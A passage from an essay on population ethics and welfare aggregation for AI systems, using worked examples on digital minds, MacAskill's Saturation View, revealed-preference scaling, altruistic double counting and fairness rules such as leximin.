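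The essay attacks policy C, saying that under it "AIs get the cosmos and humans get to live in a terrarium". It argues that nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee humans their 0.01 percent. Utilitarians may therefore have to choose between protecting humanity and keeping open the chance of an enormous total, and the essay predicts that many will choose the latter. A plain maximizer would do the same, because if protecting humans lowered the total by even 1 percent, their own welfare under C would be much too small to make up the difference.

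The evidence that people in AI companies would act like plain maximizers is weaker. The AI Frontiers essay cites one researcher, Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. Much of the remaining evidence is friendships, marriages and past jobs that link company staff to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction.

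A commenter on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* replies that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control, because AIs might have no well-being, might suffer, or might fail to build a flourishing future. Suppose a world of AIs would have a million times the welfare of a human one if AIs can be happy. Even if the chance of that is only 1 percent, and AIs otherwise feel nothing, the expected total is 10,000 times the human one, so doubt about whether AIs feel anything isn't enough reason to prefer the human world. The possibility of suffering is a much stronger reason, since a 1 percent chance of equally great misery would cancel the whole expected gain. A utilitarian also has reason to wait and find out, because extinction is irreversible.

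These answers apply only while the facts are uncertain. If everyone knew that the AIs were happy and would stay happy, a simple utilitarian would again favour policy B. The same commenter replies that even then, a conclusion can be unwelcome and still be right. Impartial utilitarianism would also have required slave owners to free their slaves, which they wouldn't have liked either. This challenges Nozick's fourth premise, which rests on our judgement that the sacrifice is unacceptable. But slave owners were defending a power over others that they had no right to, whereas the people in Nozick's example would be defending their lives.

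## When the AI can choose how many beneficiaries exist

An AI that can create digital minds chooses how many recipients there are, as well as how to divide its budget among those that already exist. Concave welfare functions then do much less to prevent a corner solution, because the AI can create another mind instead of giving more to one whose marginal welfare is falling.

Suppose the AI has a budget B and creates n lives with the same concave welfare function u. Equal shares are best, so total welfare is

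n·u(B/n)

If c is each life's share, B/n, this is the same as B × u(c)/c. The budget B is fixed, so the AI looks for the share that yields the most welfare per unit of resources. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Optimum population size*, gives the condition for this share as u(c) = c·u′(c). The left side is the welfare one more life adds, and the right side is roughly the welfare the other lives lose by giving up the c units it needs.

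Now suppose the AI has 100 units and can create two types of life. The first type has welfare √c − 1 and the second has √c − 0.5. A life of the first type needs 1 unit to reach zero welfare, where a life is neither good nor bad for whoever lives it, and a life of the second type needs 0.25.

| Number of lives | Share of each | Total welfare, first type | Total welfare, second type |
|---|---|---|---|
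| 1 | 100 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 21.6 | 26.6 |
| 25 | 4 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.5 | −58.6 | 41.4 |

The best plan is 25 lives with 4 units and a welfare of 1 each for the first type, and 100 lives with 1 unit and a welfare of 0.5 each for the second. At those amounts per life, each unit spent adds 0.25 to total welfare for the first type and 0.5 for the second, however many lives there already are. Total welfare therefore rises linearly with spending on either type, as it would for a person with linear welfare, and the whole budget goes to the second type even though each of its lives has half as much welfare.

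People who already exist compete with these new lives for resources. Suppose one existing person has welfare √x. The AI gives that person resources until their marginal welfare falls to 0.5, which happens at 1 unit, and spends the rest on new lives. The existing person gets 1 unit whether the budget is 100 or 1 million. The power to create lives thus has the same effect as the linear monster in the previous section, although none of the new minds is especially good at benefiting from resources.

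If the existing person's welfare is √x − 1, that single unit leaves them at zero. An AI that could also end lives could then raise total welfare by 0.5 by replacing them. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could cause digital minds to be replaced this way often, since a copy of the newest edition can take over the hardware at once. They add that dying young may be a serious loss for a mind that could have lived much longer. A total that counts only the welfare in each life leaves out anything else that is bad about death.

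### How good the new lives would be

The number of lives stays finite because a life needs some resources before it is worth living. If welfare were √c, with no such threshold, splitting the same budget among 100 lives would give a total of 100, splitting it among 10,000 would give 1,000, and adding lives would always raise the total. *Logarithms and Total Utilitarianism* makes a similar point about logarithmic welfare, where the first unit given to each person is "essentially wasted".

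Parfit's muzak-and-potatoes example illustrates the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that any population of excellent lives is worse than some much larger population of lives barely worth living. Greaves distinguishes this claim from a practical version, which compares only populations that the available resources could support. Maximizing total welfare implies the original claim, but it implies the practical version only under unrealistic assumptions about how welfare depends on resources.

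Even so, the best share is unlikely to be more than a few times the share at which life is neutral. In both examples it is four times as much. With a constant elasticity of marginal welfare η, the multiple is

η^(1/(η−1))

which is about 2.7 when η = 1, 2.4 when η = 1.25 and 2 when η = 2. If $1,000 a year were just enough to make life worth living, an AI using the Treasury reviewers' figure of 1.25 would give each person about $2,400 and spend the rest on creating more people.

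When lives produce some of the resources they use, the AI creates more of them and each is worse off. If every life of the first type also produced 0.75 units, the best share would fall from 4 units to 2.25. The AI would create about 67 lives instead of 25, each with half the welfare.

Giving the AI a larger budget wouldn't make anyone better off either. *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1997) studies the choice between more lives and better lives with a fixed amount of one resource. If population size can vary continuously, doubling the resource doubles the best number of lives under the total view and leaves each life's share unchanged. With a fixed population, the extra resources would go to the existing people.

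Blackorby and colleagues recommend subtracting a fixed *critical level* from the welfare of each life, so that adding a barely good life makes the outcome worse. The choice of rule makes a large difference for the second type of life with a budget of 100.

| What the AI maximizes | Number of lives | Share of each | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 100 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Welfare above a critical level of 0.5 | 25 | 4 | 1.5 |
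| Welfare above a critical level of 2 | 4 | 25 | 4.5 |
| Average welfare | 1 | 100 | 9.5 |

On the total view, the four lives in the third row are worth 18 out of a possible 50. With the critical level of 2, the hundred lives in the first row are worse than no lives at all, because each counts as −1.5. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* warns that a society that picks the wrong rule could lose almost all the value it might have had. A critical level doesn't make a mixed population optimal again, because it subtracts the same amount from every life. The AI still creates only the type that scores highest per unit of budget.

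### Many tiny minds or a few giant ones

An AI that designs minds can also choose their size. Shulman and Bostrom consider a range from insect-like minds to minds with more computing power than all of humanity has today. Total welfare is greatest with vast numbers of tiny minds if a mind's welfare grows more slowly than the resources it needs as it gets larger, and with a few giant minds if its welfare grows faster.

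Suppose a human-sized mind costs 1 unit and has a welfare of 1, and a mind that costs s has a welfare of sᵏ. The table gives total welfare from a budget of 100.

| Exponent k | 10,000 minds costing 0.01 each | 100 human-sized minds | One mind costing 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 104.7 | 100 | 95.5 |
| 1.01 | 95.5 | 100 | 104.7 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Shulman and Bostrom think human-sized minds would be the best choice only if the relationship between a mind's size and its well-being had a threshold or kink close to our own size. That would be a suspicious coincidence unless the concept of well-being is anchored in human experience. Even if our size were the best one, our design probably wouldn't be. For example, much of the cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as sighted people.

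Nobody has measured k, and there are arguments for values both above and below 1. *On Moral Scaling Laws* describes a view on which moral weight depends on the product of the numbers of components in each role. With two roles, doubling both numbers would quadruple the weight, so k would be 2. But the post also says that each interaction may matter less in a larger system, which could push k below 1. Reducing Suffering's *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?* describes another option, treating a mind as one unified agent whatever its size, which would make k zero and favour the smallest mind that qualifies. The essay also warns that people have a vested interest in disregarding small brains, since life is much harder if insects count morally.

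An AI therefore has to bet on the value of k. Between k = 0.99 and k = 1.01, the totals in the table differ by only about 10 percent, but the AI switches from creating ten thousand minds to one.

### The Monoculture Recommendation

In all these cases, the AI fills the world with copies. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill based on joint work with Christian Tarsney, calls this the Monoculture Recommendation. This is the claim that, with fixed resources, no other population is better than one made up only of exact copies of a few beings.

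The draft traces the preference for copies to two principles that almost all theories of population ethics accept. Under *Pareto*, if the same beings exist in two worlds, and one world is better for some of them and worse for none, that world is better. Under *Anonymity*, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of beings at each welfare level.

If a musician, a sailor and a mathematician have welfare levels of 8, 9 and 10, raising the first two to 10 makes the world better, by Pareto. The improved world is exactly as good, by Anonymity, as one that contains three identical mathematicians, all at 10. Three copies of the mathematician are therefore better than the three different people at their original welfare levels.

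This argument compares worlds that have the same number of people but need different amounts of resources. Suppose the three lives need 4, 6 and 10 units of resources. Together they need 20, while three mathematicians would need 30. With 20 units, an AI that maximizes total welfare would create five copies of the musician, the worst-off of the three, for a total welfare of 40 instead of 27.

To apply the two principles to a fixed budget, we also need to compare what different types of life cost. For each level of welfare, some type of life reaches it at the lowest cost, and if only welfare levels matter, there is no reason to pay for a more expensive type. The best population therefore needs at most one type of life for each welfare level, and only one type in total if everyone should be equally well off.

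### The Saturation View

MacAskill finds this recommendation implausible and proposes that variety has value of its own. His Saturation View places every possible type of life or experience on a map, with similar types close together. Each life adds its welfare to its own point and to a small area around it. The more welfare an area already has, the less value extra welfare there adds to the world, and there is a limit to how much value each area can contribute.

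Forethought's draft gives a toy version of the theory that uses a map of nine cells, each worth at most 1. A single type of life can reach at most six cells, so a monoculture is worth less than 6 however many copies it contains, while a varied population can approach 9.

In *The Saturation View*, a follow-up post that answers readers' comments, MacAskill says that the second of two identical lives adds almost as much value as the first. He contrasts this with the theory that two identical experiences are a single experience. On that theory, an exact copy would add nothing, but a copy with one background colour changed would add its full value, so the AI would produce endless trivial variations.

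To apply the view to a budget, return to the lives with welfare √c − 1 and √c − 0.5, and suppose the two types are far apart on the map. Let a type with total welfare T contribute

1,000T/(T + 1,000)

to the value of the world. The first unit of welfare counts for almost 1, and no type can contribute more than 1,000.

| Budget | Lives of first type | Lives of second type |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 |
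| 828 | 0 | 828 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 1,343 | 4,627 |
| 100,000 | 14,523 | 41,907 |

With a large budget, the AI creates a mixed population, but with a small one it still creates only the second type. As in the earlier example with ln(1 + x), the first unit adds only a limited amount of value, so the AI may create none of an inefficient type. MacAskill prefers a version in which value stays almost proportional to welfare until there are perhaps trillions of trillions of trillions of near-copies. Under that version, an AI with any ordinary budget would create a monoculture.

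The draft also uses the view to block the Repugnant Conclusion. It assumes that barely good lives can cover only a small part of the map, so no number of them can match a varied population of excellent lives. A commenter on the forum summary of *The Saturation View* calls this assumption ad hoc, because mediocre lives might be just as varied as excellent ones. MacAskill's partial answer is that some experiences, such as creative insight, don't come in a barely pleasant form.

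### Lives elsewhere

A theory is *separable* if its ranking of options doesn't depend on people whom the choice doesn't affect. The Saturation View isn't separable. Suppose distant aliens already have 9,000 units of welfare in lives just like those of the second type. On this view, another unit of welfare in such lives would count for only about 0.01, so an AI with a budget of 100 should create 25 lives of the first type instead of 100 of the second. The AI's best choice therefore depends on whether the aliens exist, which it may have no way of finding out.

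Forethought's draft accepts this as unavoidable, since a population is varied only if its members differ. It argues that the effect is usually small, because each life covers a tiny area of the map and two small populations will rarely overlap. It adds that if trillions of exact copies of ancient Egypt had already existed, that would seem relevant to whether we should create another.

A commenter on *The Saturation View* replies that the Repugnant Conclusion also depends on enormous numbers, so a theory designed to avoid it can't dismiss its own problems at that scale as abnormal. The reply is especially strong for an AI that might create that many minds.

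*Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* raises the same complaint against a different theory, which adds up the average welfare of separate groups. The paper also objects that this theory can rank one outcome above another even when the same people exist in both and every one of them is worse off in the first.

Suffering makes the problem worse. If its badness saturates by the same formula and 99,000 units of similar suffering already exist, another 100 units count for only 0.01. The AI should then accept those 100 units in exchange for a single new kind of life with a welfare of 0.02. MacAskill considers his view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. He could let suffering add up without a ceiling, but then even a tiny chance of enough suffering would outweigh a near-certain utopia.

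### Variety that nobody enjoys

Elliott Thornley objects that moving from a world of identical excellent lives to a varied one makes some lives worse and none better. MacAskill grants that the change may benefit nobody. He replies that the claim is about the pattern of value in the world, and that strict Pareto would also rule out any value in art or nature beyond what they do for people.

MacAskill also compares the choice with one inside a single life. Most people wouldn't want to repeat their best moment forever, even if it never bored them, and a moment isn't wronged by being less than the best. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because variety within a life enriches the person living it, and no one is in that position across separate lives. He answers that the boundaries between people may not matter morally, but this will persuade only those who already believe it.

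Some readers doubt the intuition itself. One commenter on *The Saturation View* thinks it counts variety twice, because the welfare figures should already include any boredom or loss of novelty. A reader of Forethought's newsletter argues that a diverse world seems better because it would be better for its inhabitants, who would meet people unlike themselves. If so, an AI that maximizes total welfare already has a reason to create different people, but only within each community. A reader of MacAskill's replies notes that the AI could still copy the best community over and over, but finds copies of an improved Earth much less disturbing than copies of one person.

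The view can also affect people who already exist. If it is applied to whole lives, an AI should favour people with unusual lives over people with common ones, even when those with common lives are worse off and would gain more. MacAskill leans towards applying it to experiences instead, mainly for this reason.

### Counting only people who exist anyway

A simpler way to keep new lives from using up the budget is to give them no weight. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". The existing person with welfare √x would then get all 100 units instead of 1. If there were several existing people, the AI would divide the budget among them as it would for any fixed population.

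The drawback is that this view also gives no weight to future generations. On a strict version, we have no moral reason to limit climate change for their sake, and we may have a reason not to if doing so burdens people alive today. Shulman and Bostrom expect most people to reject the strict version for this reason. Some versions make an exception and count lives that would be bad, so an AI following them would still have to avoid creating minds that suffer.

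A compromise is to give existing people extra weight. If the welfare of the person whose welfare is √x counts ten times as much as that of a new person, the AI gives that existing person 100 units before it creates anyone, and no more after that, even with a budget of 1 million.

None of these rules helps once the new minds exist, because those minds then count as existing people. The rules also don't restrain an existing digital mind that can use extra hardware to run faster, because the additional experience goes to someone who already exists.

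## Adding up welfare as each person defines it

So far, every example has taken people's welfare functions as given. An AI that has to learn them can let each person define what makes their own life go well, and infer that definition from their choices, as Russell's machine does. This respects people's judgement about their own lives, but when the AI adds up the results, it may give someone everything or nothing for reasons that have little to do with how well off anyone is.

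### Choices have no common unit

Economists call the number they infer from choices a *utility*. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, and an economist assigns water a utility of 0 and tea a utility of 1. If the person is indifferent between coffee for certain and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of tea and a 30 percent chance of water, then coffee has a utility of 0.7. The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, and a scale from 5 to 105 would describe the same choices.

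Adding a constant to someone's utility doesn't affect how an AI divides its budget among a fixed group, because the constant raises every option equally. (It does matter if the AI can create people, because each new person adds the constant to the total.) Multiplying someone's utility by a constant can change the division. If two people both choose as if they maximize √x, the AI should split 100 units equally. If it records the first person's utility as 100√x, it predicts the same choices but gives that person 99.99 units and the other 0.01. Only the unit of utility has changed, so the first person doesn't gain more from resources the way a utility monster would. If both utilities were linear, any multiplier above 1 on the first person's utility would give that person everything.

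People's mistakes don't reveal the unit either. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the model that AI researchers most often use for imperfect choosers. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to

exp(β × expected utility)

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Multiplying the utilities by 100 and dividing β by 100 leaves every probability unchanged. A designer who gives everyone the same β for convenience has therefore chosen a common unit without meaning to. Someone who picks their favourite of two options 88 percent of the time then appears to care twice as much as someone who picks theirs 73 percent of the time, and an AI dividing money between them would reward decisiveness.

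In *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications*, Kaarel Hänni suggests some ways to find a real common unit. Researchers could ask what trade-off two people would accept if neither knew which of the two they would be, run experiments on twins, or count the smallest differences in sensation that each person can notice. Each method needs an assumption that choices alone don't supply.

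### Equal range and equal variance

A simpler solution is to stipulate a common scale for everyone. With *equal range*, the AI sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. Multiplying someone's utility by 100 then has no effect, because the AI divides it by a range that is also 100 times as large.

This ignores how much each person has at stake. Suppose the AI has one dose of a medicine that could either cure one person's headache or save another's life. Each person scores 1 with the dose and 0 without it, so the AI is indifferent about who gets it. The AI could measure the range over whole lives instead of the options at hand, but then it has to decide which imaginable lives to include.

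Equal range prevents one enormous being from taking everything, but it also favours those who are easily satisfied, so a large number of them can take everything instead. Suppose there are a thousand of Shulman and Bostrom's minds that only want someone to press a red button once. Each press uses 0.1 units, and the AI has 100 units. There is also one person, whose utility is √x/10, which runs from 0 with nothing to 1 with the whole budget. The AI should press every button and leave the person with nothing, because even the last press raises a mind's score from 0 to 1, while giving those 0.1 units to the person would add only 0.03.

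With *equal variance*, the AI rescales each person's utilities so that they average 0 across the options and have a variance (the average squared distance from that average) of 1. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for this method in 2013, and MacAskill has recommended it for the related problem of weighing moral theories. Equal variance gives more weight to narrow wishes. Suppose there are 100 equally likely options. Someone who likes only one and is indifferent among the rest has a utility gap of about 10 between that option and the others, while someone who likes 50 equally and is indifferent among the rest has a gap of 2. The method also ignores real differences in stakes, and it needs a list of options with a probability for each, so splitting one option into several similar ones can change the result.

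### How exaggeration pays

Suppose a town asks an AI to choose between a library, a pool and a car park for two residents. The first prefers the library but would be fairly happy with the pool, while the second prefers the pool.

| | Library | Pool | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| First resident's true utility | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second resident's true utility | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total with equal range, both honest | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
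| Total with equal range, first resident claims to hate the pool | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total with equal variance, both honest | 1.14 | 1.39 | −2.52 |
| Total with equal variance, first resident claims to hate the pool | 1.41 | 0.52 | −1.93 |

If both are honest, the pool wins. If the first resident claims that the pool is as bad as the car park, the library wins under either method. Under equal variance, the lie also shrinks the first resident's gap between the library and the car park from 2.43 to 2.12. That may deter someone who doesn't know what others want and fears ending up with the car park, but this resident knows that the second dislikes it too.

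The result also depends on the car park, which nobody wants. If the AI removes it from the list, each resident has a best option and a worst one, and the pool ties instead of winning.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to AI systems that maximize aggregate preferences partly because such systems give people an incentive to misreport what they want. A digital mind that can edit itself might not need to lie, because it could make itself hate the pool. Its report would then be true, so a perfect lie detector wouldn't help.

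Exaggeration can also move the allocation away from a corner. Suppose two people with linear utility compete for 100 units under equal range. If one claims to have no use for more than 90 units, each unit up to 90 counts for 1/90 instead of 1/100, so the AI gives that person 90 first. The other can then claim a limit of 89. They keep undercutting each other until both claim 50, where neither gains by going lower and each gets 50 units.

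### Attitudes to risk

Even with a common scale, the AI needs to know how quickly each person's marginal welfare falls. Choices between gambles seem to reveal this. Someone who is indifferent between 50 units for certain and a coin toss for 100 or nothing has linear utility over these amounts. Someone who would accept 25 for certain instead of the toss could have the utility function √x, since √25 is half of √100. Utility inferred this way is concave only if the person is risk-averse.

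The next table shows what happens when the AI divides 100 units between that cautious person and people with other attitudes to risk. Everyone's utility runs from 0 with nothing to 1 with all 100 units.

| Other person's attitude to risk | Amount they would accept instead of the coin toss | Other person's share | Cautious person's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally cautious (√x) | 25 | 50 | 50 |
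| Neutral (x) | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Risk-seeking (x²) | 71 | 93 | 7 |

If two people are both risk-seeking, their utilities are convex, so the AI maximizes the sum by giving everything to one of them. A taste for gambling can therefore produce the corner solution that falling marginal welfare was supposed to prevent.

Whether the AI is making a mistake depends on what these utilities measure. The economist John Harsanyi, who defended utilitarianism from the 1950s onwards, held that they measure how much outcomes matter to people. If you would risk a lot for a small chance of some prize, the prize must be very important to you. On this view, the gambler in the last row really gains more from the later units, and the AI is right to favour the gambler.

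Amartya Sen disputed this in the 1970s, and the economist John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. We can infer from a person's choices that they maximize the expected value of some function u, but not that u is their welfare. Suppose the risk-neutral person's welfare is √x, like the cautious person's. They would still be risk-neutral about x if they liked taking risks with their own welfare and so maximized the expected value of its square, which is x. Someone whose welfare is x and who is neutral about risking it would make exactly the same choices. Adding up people's utilities means adding up their welfare only if everyone is neutral about risks to their own welfare, and we can't tell from their choices whether they are.

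If Sen and Weymark are right and both people in the second row have welfare √x, the AI lowers total welfare from 14.1 to 13.7 by dividing the budget 75–25. There is evidence of intensity besides attitudes to risk, such as reported well-being, though Harsanyi can reply that none of it is better. Groom and Maddison's British estimate of η was higher from insurance purchases than from reported well-being, and the gap was about three times its standard error. The samples and methods also differed, so the gap doesn't settle the dispute, but it should make a designer wary of measuring welfare only by attitudes to risk.

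People may also agree to a corner in advance because they disagree about the future. Suppose two risk-neutral people will share 100 units tomorrow. The first thinks there is an 80 percent chance of rain, and the second thinks there is a 20 percent chance. If the AI promises everything to the first person if it rains and to the second if it doesn't, each expects 80 units instead of the 50 they would get from an equal split. If their welfare were logarithmic instead, the person who predicted better would get only 80 units, and the other would get 20. In his slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell cites a general result of this kind, which he proved with Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai: an AI serving several people shifts weight towards those whose predictions come true.

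### When people care about each other

Many people would say their lives go better when their children or friends do well. An AI that lets each person define their own welfare has to count this too.

Suppose A, B and C share 100 units, and each one's own welfare equals the units they receive. A cares only about A, but B and C each add half of A's welfare to their own. The AI then maximizes

a + (b + 0.5a) + (c + 0.5a) = 2a + b + c

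A unit given to A counts twice, so A gets all 100. If the AI ignored the concern for A, every division would be equally good. With logarithmic own welfare, A's welfare still counts twice, so A gets 50 units and the other two people get 25 each. If the AI ignored the concern for A in this case, each person would get 33.3.

With linear welfare, giving A everything is easier to defend than it looks. Under equal shares, B's welfare is 33.3 plus half of A's 33.3, or 50. It is also 50 when A has everything, and the same is true for C. A therefore gains without making B or C worse off. With logarithmic welfare, the AI's split leaves B and C worse off by their own standards than equal shares would. If B could divide resources between themselves and A, A would get half as much as B. The AI gives A twice as much as B, because it adds B's and C's concern for A to the full weight that A already has.

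Hänni's primer generalizes the example with a matrix of caring. Let xⱼ be person j's personal utility, roughly how much they enjoy their own life, and let wᵢⱼ be how much person i cares about person j. What person i tries to maximize is

uᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ

where everyone gives themselves a weight of 1 and nobody gives anyone a negative weight. A mother might give her partner and each of her children a weight of ½ and each stranger 1/10,000. Here is the matrix for A, B and C.

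| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cares | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B cares | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| C cares | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A row shows how much one person cares about others, and a column total shows how much everyone cares about that column's person. If an AI adds up all the uᵢ, it weights people by their column totals, so it favors those whom others care about most. If A had 1,000 admirers instead of two, and everyone had logarithmic welfare, A would get 33.4 of the 100 units and each admirer 0.067. Hänni's social planner avoids this weighting by adding up only the personal utilities.

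Double counting distorts the division only when people's concern for each other is uneven. If everyone in a group cares equally about everyone else, all the column totals are the same, and the division is the same as if nobody cared about anyone else.

### Alice and Bob's apartment

*Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) gives an example in which counting concern for others leaves everyone worse off, even though the concern is mutual and equal. Alice and Bob could rent a larger apartment, with a study for her and a lounge for him, for an extra $250 a month. Each would pay $100 for their own room and $50 for the other to have theirs. The benefits seem to total $300, so they take the apartment and split the extra rent. Each now pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them, and each also regrets that the other has done the same.

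The mistake is to count Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge but not her displeasure at his rent. If the analyst counts both, or neither, the apartment is worth taking only if it costs less than $200. Bergstrom recommends counting neither and adding up only private values. In the published version, *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (2006), he recommends this only if people's concern for others respects those others' private preferences.

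The error could be large. Bergstrom cites a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina. On average, respondents said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. The payments were hypothetical, which may have inflated them, but even a fifth of that amount would double the measured benefit.

Bergstrom's result is meant to help an analyst find projects that could leave everyone better off with a suitable division of costs, not to divide a budget. He says that such an analysis can't tell us whether to adopt a project without instructions on how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. An AI that maximizes the sum of welfare does weigh them, so it needs a separate argument for leaving people's concern for others out of that sum.

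### Untangling mutual concern

Alice may care about everything that makes Bob happy, including his concern for her. Her welfare then depends on his, which depends on hers, and so on. Bell and Keeney objected that this counts the same benefit repeatedly and proposed using only each person's own enjoyment.

Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, show that one can usually solve the circle like any other pair of equations. Suppose person 1 gives a weight of k₁ to their own enjoyment v₁ and the rest to person 2's overall welfare V₂, and person 2 does the same in reverse:

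V₁ = k₁v₁ + (1 − k₁)V₂

V₂ = k₂v₂ + (1 − k₂)V₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

V₁ = (k₁v₁ + (1 − k₁)k₂v₂) / (1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂))

so the endless echo adds up to a finite weight on each person's enjoyment. With k₁ = 0.5 and k₂ = 0.8, V₁ is 0.56v₁ + 0.44v₂ and V₂ is 0.11v₁ + 0.89v₂.

The method fails if both people care only about each other, because the equations reduce to V₁ = V₂, which leaves the shared value undetermined. Concern can also be too strong. If each person adds twice the other's welfare to their own enjoyment, the solution is V₁ = −(v₁ + 2v₂)/3, so more enjoyment for either person lowers the welfare of both. Simon and colleagues rule this out by making each person's weights add up to one. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, uses matrix theory to study when such a system gives each person a unique set of preferences over allocations.

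Untangling the preferences doesn't make it fair to add them up. In the example, V₁ + V₂ is 0.67v₁ + 1.33v₂, so the AI gives the more selfish person twice the weight. That person gets all 100 units if enjoyment is linear and 66.7 if it is logarithmic. One defense is that the altruist is partly satisfied when the other person does well, and so needs less. But this weighting gives people a reason to appear or become selfish. Simon and colleagues don't recommend adding the values up. They aim to model what each person wants, and explicitly leave aside what would be best for society.

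### Counting only the self-regarding part

If the AI counts only personal utilities, A, B and C have equal weights again, and nobody gains by caring less about others. One objection is that the AI no longer lets people define their own welfare. Bergstrom reports Hanemann's view that a value based on altruism is as legitimate as any other.

In an example from Hänni, two parents are thinking of buying their child an expensive toy. It would add 10 to the child's personal utility, and paying for it would take 9 from each parent's. Each parent cares about the child as much as about themselves, but not about the other parent. Each parent therefore sees a gain of 10 − 9 = 1, and all three people want the toy. But the total of their personal utilities would fall by 8, so an AI that counts only those would refuse to buy it. Hänni notes that this conflict can't arise if at least one person affected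 is perfectly altruistic. A parent who cared equally about all three would see the loss of 8 and object.

The AI can ignore people's concern for others when it divides its budget and then let them give away what they receive, so the parents could still buy the toy themselves. In the logarithmic example, A, B and C would get 33.3 units each. B and C would keep all of theirs, because a unit is worth half as much to them in A's hands as in their own. Counting their concern for A when dividing the budget leads instead to the division of 50, 25 and 25, which leaves B and C with 8.3 fewer units each, although they would choose to give A nothing.

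This works less well when people can't act on their concern individually. Hänni describes a country of ten million rich people who could each give $100 to one of ten million poor people abroad. Everyone has logarithmic welfare, and the rich are 100 times as wealthy as the poor. A citizen who gives each stranger's welfare a weight of 1/1,000 won't donate $100, since that requires a weight of at least 1/100. But the citizen would vote for a law that made every rich person donate, because it would help ten million people for the same personal cost. An AI that looked only at private gifts would miss this concern.

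Separating the two kinds of value is also hard for some goods, such as a wilderness that people want to preserve but never expect to visit. For car safety, Jones-Lee and colleagues could ask British adults what they would pay for a device that protected only the driver, and then for one that also protected passengers. No such comparison is available for the wilderness. When Stevens and colleagues followed up with people who had offered to pay for restoring animal populations, about 40 percent said they wanted to do their fair share, a motive that is neither private enjoyment nor simple concern for the animals.

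Two newer works look for a compromise. *The Value of Public Goods in Altruistic Societies*, a doctoral thesis, finds that including altruism in people's valuations respects their right to decide what they value, but may produce figures that a cost-benefit test can't use. *Citizen preferences and BCA* proposes asking people what they would pay if they didn't know which member of society they would be. This counts each person's concern for others and gives everyone's preferences equal weight. An AI could ask the same question, but the answers would also reflect how cautious people are, so the dispute about risk would apply here too.

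### Sadism and envy

Some people want others to do badly. Suppose B and C each subtract half of A's welfare from their own instead of adding it. A's column total is then 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so A gets nothing and B and C get 50 each, even with logarithmic welfare, which guaranteed everyone a share in the earlier examples. If a third person did the same, A's total would be negative, and the AI would have a reason to take away whatever A already had.

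Russell's slides propose to "zero out" such preferences, and list sadism, pride and envy as examples. Without the negative weights, A, B and C get 33.3 units each. But the proposal removes only negative concern, so people with fewer friends would still get less. If B and C were fond of A, for example, their positive weights would remain, and A would still get 50.

Giving sadistic preferences zero weight departs from letting people define their own welfare. Hänni softens this departure by doubting that anyone who thought carefully about it would still want another person to suffer for its own sake. If he is right, the AI would only be anticipating what people would want on reflection. But this is a guess about human nature, and a designer who drops the preference even when it survives reflection needs another reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the theory of rational choice can't provide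 one, because it has no standard for which preferences are acceptable. They would have AI systems follow standards that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on.

Envy is harder to exclude than sadism, because it can mean either a wish for others to have less or a harm to the person who feels it. Suppose B loses half a unit of happiness for every unit that A receives, because they are neighbours and B feels poor by comparison. B may not wish A any harm. An AI that ignores this loss as envy will overestimate how happy B is, but one that counts it will give A less because of how B feels.

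## Objectives and limits that keep a share for everyone

An AI that maximizes total welfare could leave someone with nothing, even if everyone agreed on how to measure welfare. A designer can try to prevent this by changing the *aggregation rule*, which combines individual welfare levels into one score. Or the designer can keep the sum and limit how the AI may spend its budget.

One hard case is enough to compare most of these remedies. An AI has 100 units to divide between Mona and Ned, who start with nothing. Mona's welfare is 100 times the number of units she receives, and Ned's is equal to the number he receives.

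| Aggregation rule | Mona's units | Ned's units | Mona's welfare | Ned's welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Sum of square roots | 99 | 1 | 9,901 | 1 | 9,902 |
| Product | 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 50 | 5,050 |
| Isoelastic, parameter 2 | 9 | 91 | 909 | 91 | 1,000 |
| Leximin (worst-off first) | 1 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 198 |

All five rules belong to one family, which Chen and Hooker describe under the name alpha fairness. If uᵢ is person i's welfare, the AI adds up

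uᵢ^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ)

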